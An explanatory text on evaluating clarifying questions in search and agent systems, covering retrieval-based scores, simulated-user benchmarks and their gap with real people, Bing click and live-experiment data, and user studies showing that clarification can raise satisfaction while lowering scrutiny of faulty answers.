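For a search assistant, the evaluator can check whether relevant documents move up the results. Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Qulac for this purpose in *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*. It contains 198 search requests with 762 facets, and assessors had already judged which documents are relevant to each facet. Crowd workers looked through search results and wrote questions about each request. Other workers saw a request, one facet and one question, and replied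 as if they wanted that facet. They could write "No answer" if the question was about something the facet didn't cover.

To score a question, a program adds it and the reply to the original request, searches again, and checks where the documents relevant to that facet appear. For conversations with one to three questions, the table shows how often the first document was relevant and nDCG@20, a score that covers the first 20 documents and gives more credit to relevant ones near the top.

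| | First document relevant | nDCG@20 |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 18.4% | 0.147 |
| Worst available question | 14.5% | 0.148 |
| Question chosen by the researchers' model | 26.6% | 0.186 |
| Best available question | 38.2% | 0.208 |

The best question doubles the chance that the first document is relevant but raises nDCG@20 by only 41%. The measure should therefore match the product. An assistant that reads out one result gains more from a good question than a page that lists 20, and loses more from a bad one.

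No system could reach the figures for the best question, because the researchers picked that question separately for each facet after seeing the search results. In the "defender" example, this means asking each user about the meaning they have in mind, whether the series or the vehicle. A real assistant knows only the request, so it has to ask all of these users the same first question.

Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions*, scored the ClariQ data in the same way. On the test set, the first document was relevant in 22.7% of searches when no question was asked and 42.8% when the best question was asked. The six automatic methods for choosing a question reached 21.2% to 24.5%, about the same as not asking. On the smaller validation set, the same methods had been clearly better than not asking, at 23.1%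 to 30.0% against 20.6%.

The researchers also had people compare two of the models in 120 pairs of conversations. People preferred the clarifying questions of the model with the better search results in 56% of the pairs, which the researchers take as support for the automatic score. But that is 67 wins to 53, a difference that could easily be chance. With only two systems to rank, the human and automatic rankings would also agree half the time by chance.

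A question's score also depends on what the search program does with the reply. Sekulić, Łajewska and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Usefulness of Clarifying Questions and Answers for Conversational Search*, labelled 150 exchanges from ClariQ and found that in 32% of them the reply only rejected what the question offered. In one, a user wants information on hobby stores, the system asks whether they want to know the hours of operation, and the user says "No." A program that adds the whole exchange to the request then searches for hours of operation, which the user has ruled out.

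Sekulić and colleagues trained a classifier on these labelled exchanges, then used it on a second dataset to find exchanges in which neither the question nor the reply was useful. Adding these exchanges to the request lowered the quality of the top three results by 13%, compared with never asking. But a "no" can be useful if the system interprets it correctly. In the "defender" example, a "no" to the vehicle lets the assistant switch to the series. If the search program just matches the word "vehicle", it returns pages about vehicles whatever the user replied, and asking the question doesn't improve the results. A low retrieval score can therefore come from the search program, so it helps to read some of the searches before attributing the score to the question generator.

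Retrieval scores also leave out the user's effort and the flow of the conversation. The question about how many elephants Zurich zoo has would score very well for a user who wanted to know that, although the ClariQ organisers consider it unnatural. The workers replied only to the questions in the collection, so the evaluator needs somebody to answer a newly generated question before scoring it.

### Finishing a task with a simulated user

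Most recent benchmarks use a language model as a simulated user to answer the questions. The evaluator removes some details from a complete task and gives the rest to an agent, a program that carries out tasks with tools. The simulated user has the missing details, and a final test checks whether the agent did the task correctly.

In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, a model turns the title of a bug report into an opening request. A further prompt removes any details that would let the agent skip the conversation. The researchers reviewed every request and changed only 13%, so this step needs little human work.

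Which questions succeed depends on the rules for the simulated user. *ClarEval* (2026), also about coding, uses a lookup table. For example, if the requirement to sort a list in descending order has been removed from a task, the table holds the reply "Sort it descending" for any question about order. Every agent gets the same reply, but the program has to recognise the topic from keywords. In *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which covers tasks in computational science, a language model answers from the complete specification. If the specification doesn't contain the answer, the model tells the agent to make a reasonable assumption.

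*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of ambiguous questions, uses a stricter test. Its simulated user gives a prepared reply only if the system's question means the same as a prepared clarifying question, and otherwise returns "irrelevant". As with a single reference question, a sensible question about another gap in the request is not rewarded.

Task success also depends on how well the agent does the task once it has the information. The small model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained to ask about bug reports led to success on 36.8% of tasks with 3.0 questions on average. GPT-5 reached a similar rate with 5.1 questions. The small model's rate is 88% of the rate with the full report, which must therefore be about 42%. The agent fails on most of these tasks even with the full report, and better questions cannot prevent those failures. An evaluator should run the agent with the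 shortened description, with the shortened description plus questions, and with the full description, then report how much of the gap in success rate between the first and last the questions close.

Evaluations can account for the burden of asking in two ways. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, divides the gain in success by the number of questions. A system that gains 10 points with one question scores 10, while one that gains 24 points with three questions scores only 8, even though users of the second system finish more tasks. In *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to decide when to ask, questions and tool use share a limited number of steps. A needless question can leave the agent with too few steps to finish, which lowers its success rate.

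An agent can succeed at a task without understanding the request. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that choose items on websites for a user. It reviews 78 successful runs by four models on tasks where the agent could ask a clarifying question. In 69 of them, when the agent chose an item, the request could still be read in at least two ways that called for different items. Only three successes followed a clarifying reply. The agents had mostly guessed, and the final check gave them full credit.

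An evaluator can reduce the advantage of guessing by running each request several times with a different intent each time. With three intents, an assistant that always takes "defender" to mean the vehicle would succeed in one run out of three, however common that meaning is in practice.

### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people replace the simulated user in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests about flights and online orders. The people and 31 language models, all acting as users, dealt with the same agent on the same 165 tasks.

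The researchers combined six comparisons into an index from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour: style, how much information the user gives at once, how the user seeks clarification, and how the user reacts to errors. For each kind of behaviour, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the model's average and H is the people's. If people expressed doubt in 20% of conversations and the simulated users in 5%, the score would be 40. The other two comparisons cover the agent's success rate and the ratings that users gave it afterwards.

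The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave all their information early, and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to quietly change course instead of objecting. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. They also rated it higher than people did, and GPT-5.1 overstated the overall score by 18% of the rating scale. Using a more capable model doesn't reliably help, and the four models trained specially to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

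Even the people in this study were playing a role from written instructions, so they knew exactly what they wanted. Customers who only half understand their own problems may differ from simulated users even more.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the retail tasks from τ-bench with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct the results. They were also poorer substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English than for other speakers.

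If two question generators differ by less than those 9 points, the evaluator should check whether their order holds with another simulated user. *SCICONVBENCH* includes such a check, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each played the user on the same 80 cases. But all three could be unrealistically patient, so agreement among them doesn't replace a test with people.

This kind of simulation is a particularly poor test of clarifying questions, because the simulated user is given the missing details in its prompt and instructed to report them correctly. It doesn't forget, misread the question or lose interest. An evaluator could make it answer wrongly 15% of the time and see which systems recover, though real users' mistakes are probably concentrated on confusing questions rather than random.

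### Clicks on clarifying questions

Clicks come from users with real needs. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* covers 74.6 million displays of Bing's clarification pane, which offers ready-made answers. Wording made a large difference, with "What are you trying to do?" drawing several times as many clicks as questions of the form "Which one do you mean?"

Layout also affects clicks. The researchers collected about 133,000 cases in which Bing had shown the same question and answers with two neighbouring answers swapped. Answers further to the left generally attracted more clicks, and so did longer answers, which take up more space on the screen. A generator that writes longer answers could therefore get more clicks without asking better questions.

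Which requests benefit most from a question also depends on whether usefulness is measured by clicks or by search results. In Qulac, the best question improved search results more when the request was ambiguous (its words have several meanings) than when it was faceted (the meaning is clear but the topic has several sides), and slightly more when the request was short. On Bing, users clicked on panes for faceted requests about twice as often as on panes for ambiguous ones, and the click rate rose with the length of the request.

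The Bing researchers suggest that most users skip the pane because one meaning of an ambiguous request usually dominates and the top results already cover it. Users of a voice assistant have no list of results to turn to, so click rates from a search page may understate how much a question about an ambiguous word would help them.

Satisfaction labels are a third measure of usefulness. Rahmani and colleagues analysed the labels in MIMICS and a later dataset, MIMICS-Duo, and found that short and ambiguous requests benefited most from clarification. This agrees with the search results but not with the clicks. The labels and clicks also differ on wording. Annotators rated 94% of the questions of the form "What would you like to know about X?" as Good in MIMICS and 75% in MIMICS-Duo, but this common wording had a relatively low click rate on Bing.

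The evidence is weaker for "What are you trying to do?", one of the most clicked wordings. It got no Good labels in MIMICS and only Good labels in MIMICS-Duo, which contains just 22 different questions. Clicks and labels both indicate that two ready-made answers are too few. Panes with two answers drew slightly fewer clicks than average, and 65% of them were rated Good in MIMICS-Duo, compared with 85% of panes with five answers.

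Neither clicks nor labels show whether the user found what they wanted. The Bing researchers therefore looked for signs of dissatisfaction, such as leaving a result soon after opening it or rewording the search within a few minutes. These signs were 16.6% less common in sessions where users interacted with the pane than on Bing overall. The researchers caution that the comparison isn't fully representative, because Bing doesn't show the pane for many searches. Users who click on the pane may also differ from those who ignore it.

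### The live experiment on Bing

A live experiment (an A/B test) avoids the problem of self-selection by showing the old system to some users and the new one to others at random. Rosset and colleagues did this for suggested questions on Bing for one week. Their new system learned from clicks and relevance labels, and also from sequences of searches, so that it would suggest what people tend to look for next. It never saw a usefulness rating in training. These are its results relative to the old system:

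| | Change |
|---|---|
| Relevance, from human labels | +0.5% |
| Usefulness, from human ratings | +35.6% |
| Clicks on suggestions near the top of the page | +8.9% |
| Clicks on suggestions at the bottom of the page | +6.4% |
| Success rate of the whole search engine | +0.05% |

Relevance labels would have given no reason to replace the old system, yet users clicked on the new suggestions about 8% more often. The usefulness ratings correctly predicted an improvement but exaggerated its size, though they came from only 50 searches and the raters agreed only moderately (kappa 0.36). The success rate covers the whole search engine, so better suggestions can hardly change it.

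An earlier part of the study shows why the researchers didn't want to rely on clicks alone. A model trained only on clicks predicted past clicks slightly better than the new system, but raters found only 24.5% of its suggestions useful, compared with 32.0% for the old system and 43.4% for the new one. Nearly a third of the click-trained model's suggestions repeated the user's search in other words. The researchers explain that people may click on a suggestion because it phrases their search better, even though it doesn't move their search forward.

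The published live results don't include the click-only model, so it might have drawn more clicks than either of the other models. In the one live comparison, clicks and usefulness ratings rose together, so the experiment doesn't show which measure to trust when they conflict.

Live experiments are harder to run on clarifying questions. Clicking an answer in Bing's clarification pane starts a new search with a new page of results, so a user whom the question helped may look much like one who had to search twice. The evaluator needs to decide in advance how to count such visits.

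### What people do with a series of questions

A user study can record what logs don't, such as why people stop answering. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, had people look for a product by answering questions. Each participant read an Amazon product description, which then disappeared from the screen. The system asked questions of the form "Is X relevant to the product you are looking for?", and participants could answer yes, no or not sure. After each answer they saw the 16 products the system now ranked highest, and they could stop at any time.

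The study had two versions. In one, the system updated its ranking with the correct answer even when participants answered incorrectly. In the other, it used the answers they gave.

| | System used correct answers | System used participants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53 | 48 |
| Questions answered per product, average | 11.4 | 21 |
| Questions answered per product, median | 7 | 14 |
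| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Found the system helpful | 83.9% | 66% |

People answered almost twice as many questions, an average of 21, when the system worked worse. Many of them were still looking for a product that their own mistakes had pushed down the list, so a developer who saw only the average might mistake it for a sign of engagement. At an error rate of 12.2%, somebody who answers 14 questions has only about a one-in-six chance of making no mistakes, if mistakes are independent.

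The participants weren't careless, since Zou and colleagues removed people who answered at random, and wrong answers took about as long as right ones. In the version with corrected answers, 98% of participants said that the questions were easy. But a small group of questions got wrong answers almost every time, probably because their wording was unclear. For example, people can reasonably disagree about what counts as relevant in "Is X relevant?" An evaluator can use each question's error rate to find the ones that users can't answer reliably, even if the users don't notice.

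The study probably overestimates the usefulness of clarifying questions in one respect, because every participant had just read a description of exactly what they were looking for. Someone who knows only that they need new headphones would more often be unsure how to answer. Participants also did not need the product, so real shoppers might be more patient or give up sooner.

### When satisfied users check less

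People who answered clarifying questions in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues were more satisfied but accepted more faulty answers. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading the answers, compared with 81 for the other group, and felt less need to double-check them. The two groups' general trust in the assistant didn't differ measurably.

Each task involved three decisions, and the assistant asked about two of them. For a smart lock, it might ask whether the person wants to install the lock themselves. If they do, a faulty answer could recommend a lock they can install but that arrives in two weeks, although the task requires it to be in place within one.

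Participants accepted 60% of the faulty answers unchanged when the fault lay in a decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it lay in the other decision. Without any clarifying questions they accepted 39%, so nearly all of the extra acceptance concerned decisions the assistant had asked about. Participants also described the fault less often when it lay in one of those decisions (23% against 37%).

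Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel that a matter is settled once the assistant has asked about it and taken their reply into account, or they may look less closely at a recommendation because it visibly matches their own choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every recommendation followed the stated preference.

Participants rated their satisfaction before the researchers told them about the planted faults, so the ratings reflect how good the answers seemed. The ratings may have risen because the answers fit better, because people overlooked more faults, or both. Requests for a different option, which reflect preferences rather than errors, fell from 19% to 11% of answers, so the questions did help the assistant give people what they wanted.

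Whether the questions were useful on balance depends on how often the assistant is wrong. With clarifying questions, people accepted 76% of the correct answers unchanged, up from 61%, and 52% of the faulty ones, up from 39%. Suppose accepting a correct answer at once saves the user one unit of trouble and accepting a faulty one causes ten. If the questions don't change how often the assistant is wrong, they do more good than harm only while fewer than about 10% of its answers are faulty. If the trouble saved and the trouble caused are equal, the limit is just over half. Satisfaction would be higher with the questions in either case.

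The differences in satisfaction and in accepted faults are only just statistically significant (p = 0.043 and 0.034), and the drop in faults that people described, from 38% to 30%, could be due to chance. Participants also didn't have to use the lock or live in the apartment they approved. The evidence for a difference in reading time is stronger (p = 0.003), and that difference appeared even for correct answers.

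Satisfaction is still worth measuring, but on its own it can't establish that a clarifying question was useful. An evaluator can report it alongside the share of accepted answers that meet the user's stated requirements. In a test, the evaluator can check this by planting faults, especially in the topics that the questions cover, and counting how many end up in accepted answers. In a live product, the evaluator can ask users again once they know the outcome, which for the smart lock would be after the delivery date.
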